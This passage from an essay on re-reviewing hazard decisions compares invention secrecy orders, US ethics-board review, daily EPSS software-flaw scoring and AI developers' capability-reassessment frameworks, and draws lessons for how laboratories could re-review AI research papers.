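Agencies rescinded 81 orders in these five years, or about one in 370 each year. In 2018 they rescinded 77, but that was still only 1.3% of the total. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, a 2024 online essay that has since been updated, reports 102 new orders and 30 rescinded in 2025, for a total of 6,543.

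These figures also show that no orders lapsed for lack of renewal from 2021 to 2024, unless the patent office counts lapsed orders as rescinded. If any had lapsed, that year's total would be lower than the previous year's total plus new orders minus rescinded ones. For 2024, 6,155 plus 356 minus 40 is exactly 6,471, and the sums for the other three years also match.

This could mean that the inventions are still dangerous. Most seem to have military uses, though the Federation of American Scientists notes that the government has not released its current criteria, so outsiders can't check. Many orders are also fairly mild, which gives an agency less reason to lift them. About two fifths of the new orders in 2024 mainly control exports and otherwise allow wide use of the invention.

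Still, it is hard to believe that a careful yearly review would have found none of some 6,000 inventions safe to release in 2021, when many were presumably decades old. The orders were more likely renewed routinely. The agency that wanted the secrecy decides whether to continue it, and loses little by doing so. Inventors can ask for an order to be lifted, but the patent office sends the request to a defence agency to decide. The office expects only about five such requests a year. It estimates that each takes three hours of a lawyer's time, or $1,341, so the expense probably isn't what deters people.

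Agencies can release many inventions from secrecy when something forces them to review their secrecy orders. After the Second World War, the patent office rescinded 6,575 wartime orders, according to *Invention Secrecy Act*, an encyclopedia article. The end of the war had removed the reason for most of these orders at once.

This record weakens the case for automatic expiry as a remedy for needless secrecy. A laboratory whose withheld results expire after a year could renew them all with little review. Each renewal should therefore require a current reason and involve some reviewers who are new to the case. The laboratory should also publish how many restrictions it renews. If the renewal rate were 99.7%, outsiders could tell that almost no restrictions were being lifted at review, even if they couldn't see what was being withheld.

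### Why US ethics boards now review less often

By contrast, ethics boards that oversee research on people grant permission that expires. Under the Common Rule, the main US regulation for such research, a board traditionally had to review each approved study at least once a year. If the board missed the deadline, the researchers generally had to stop until it finished the review.

A revision that took general effect in January 2019 removed this requirement for much low-risk work. Boards no longer have to review a study every year if its minimal risk qualifies it for a quicker first review, or if researchers are only analysing data or collecting follow-up information from ordinary medical care. A board can still require yearly review if it records why. The agencies behind the change argued that yearly review of these studies took a lot of time and did little to protect participants.

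The regulators dropped many scheduled reviews but kept those prompted by new information. Researchers must still get approval before changing a study, and must promptly report unexpected problems that put people at risk.

The reasoning for not re-reviewing surveys and blood tests gives a laboratory only a weak reason to stop re-reviewing AI papers that looked harmless. The risk of a survey or a blood test comes mostly from what the researchers do to participants. The approved plan already describes this, so the risk usually stays the same if the plan does. But the risk of a basic AI paper comes mostly from complements that arrive later.

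The revised rule does address one risk of this kind. Researchers can often use data about people with little or no review if nobody could work out who those people are. But better software may later identify people in data that was anonymous when researchers collected it. The rule therefore requires federal agencies to consult experts at least every four years on what counts as identifiable and which new techniques might reveal people's identities. Agencies can then revisit a whole class of decisions as technology changes, without reopening thousands of studies one by one. AI laboratories could re-review families of papers the same way.

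### Re-scoring software flaws every day

Software security comes closest to continuous re-review. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will attack a publicly listed software flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to security incidents, publishes new scores for every listed flaw each day. Companies use the scores to decide which flaws to fix first.

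A machine-learning model produces the scores. The version released in 2023 used more than a thousand pieces of information about each flaw, including its age and type, who makes the software, whether attack code is public and whether people are discussing the flaw online. The developers trained the model on records of real attacks, which security companies collect from the networks they monitor. About 6% of the flaws listed by the end of 2022 appeared in those records.

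FIRST compared EPSS with the common older approach of fixing every flaw rated at least 7 out of 10 for severity. The comparison covered about 139,000 flaws scored on 1 October 2023. Attackers used 3,852 of them in the next 30 days.

| Rule | Share of all flaws flagged | Share of attacked flaws caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
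| EPSS score of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

The severity rule catches more of the attacked flaws, but only by flagging over half of all flaws. Severity measures how much damage an attack could do, and most severe flaws are never attacked. A hazard reviewer who considers only how bad a misuse would be is likewise likely to flag a lot of research that is never misused.

EPSS does so well partly because attacks on listed flaws are fairly common. The figures imply that, at the 10% threshold, it correctly cleared about 99% of the flaws that nobody attacked. If reviewers of AI papers were as good at both catching hazardous papers and clearing harmless ones, but only one paper in 1,000 was hazardous, about 6% of their flags would be correct, compared with 65% for EPSS.

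Frequent attacks also make the model accurate, because its developers can see within a month whether a score was too high or too low and correct the model. If one paper in 1,000 were hazardous, a field would have to publish nearly four million papers to produce as many cases as EPSS recorded in those 30 days, and the misuse might take years to appear.

EPSS has limits too. It counts an attack only if someone's equipment detects it, so the model may learn to give low scores to flaws that attackers exploit quietly. Its scores often rise because attack code has already appeared, so the system is partly reacting to danger that others can also see. That is not a serious fault in re-review, where the main task is to notice changes promptly. But EPSS estimates only the chance that a known flaw in a named product will be exploited in the next month, so it could not score a research finding such as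 a scaling law.

### Reassessing AI models

AI companies already reassess their models for dangerous abilities, and their safety frameworks specify when. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective training computation, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. It also called for tests every three months regardless, to allow for better prompting, tools and fine-tuning. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests. Anthropic has revised the framework several times since, but the 2024 change shows that even a well-funded company found quarterly testing hard to sustain.

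OpenAI's framework of April 2025 relies more on events to trigger a new assessment. It calls for one if the company changes how people can use a model and the earlier findings may no longer apply as a result. Its examples include letting users fine-tune the model or download its weights, which are effectively complements, though the framework doesn't use that term.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose the most serious risks, signatories must send regulators a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, and update it if they have reason to think the explanation no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident, and research showing that the original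 tests were unreliable. A developer must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, except in cases such as when nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

A research paper could trigger such an update. In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting gave developers a reason to doubt earlier tests of large models, and the code would now treat a similar discovery as grounds for reassessing a model. Some of the repeated review that basic research needs can therefore happen when developers reassess the models it affects, without anyone reviewing the paper again.

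This works because a company can usually still control access to its model, which it can't do with a published method. But it leaves the decision mainly to a developer that wants to keep selling the model. There seems to be no public count of how often a reassessment has led a company to restrict a model already in use, so it is hard to tell whether these reviews change decisions or mostly confirm them.

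A laboratory could use its tests of new models to re-review its papers with little extra work. If it already tests each new model for hacking ability, for example, it could add the methods from papers it has cleared for publication. The test would then reveal a method that was useless with last year's model but works with this year's.

### Which conditions does basic AI research meet?

| System | What reopens a decision | Who decides | How often decisions change | Main cost |
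|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers | New data and revised papers | The same advisory board | Both changed, one over six objections | Two days of an 18-member board's time |
| US pathogen policy of 2026 | A yearly check, or a change in the research or its context | Researchers, institutions, funders and a central body | No record yet | Long reviews and paused projects |
| Invention secrecy orders | Yearly renewal, or a request from the inventor | Mostly the agency that wanted secrecy | About 0.3% of orders rescinded a year, 2020 to 2024 | Lost use of the invention |
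| Human-subjects research | A yearly date for riskier studies, and changes or problems for all | An ethics board | No regular national count | The board's time |
| EPSS | A new score every day | A model scores, and each company decides what to fix | Scores can change daily | Collecting attack data |
| AI frameworks and the EU code | More computation, new uses, incidents or a fixed interval | Mainly the developer | No public count | Repeated testing |

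EPSS is the only one of the six systems with good evidence that its repeated judgements are accurate. It has many cases, its outcomes are visible, and its cases can be re-scored with little effort. Basic AI research has many papers, but very few are known to be hazardous, so reviewers have few useful cases to learn from. Its outcomes are also hard to see. A company can often tell which flaw an intruder used, but a language model draws on thousands of papers, so it is hard to trace an attack that relied on one back to any particular paper.

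Quick re-scoring is more feasible than a thorough second review. A thorough review takes a lot of work, as it did for the H5N1 board, but checking a condition that the first reviewer wrote down can take little.

Laboratories could immediately make decisions to withhold results expire unless renewed, since this requires only a new rule. But the rule would apply only to withheld results, and the secrecy orders suggest that it would achieve little if renewal were a formality.
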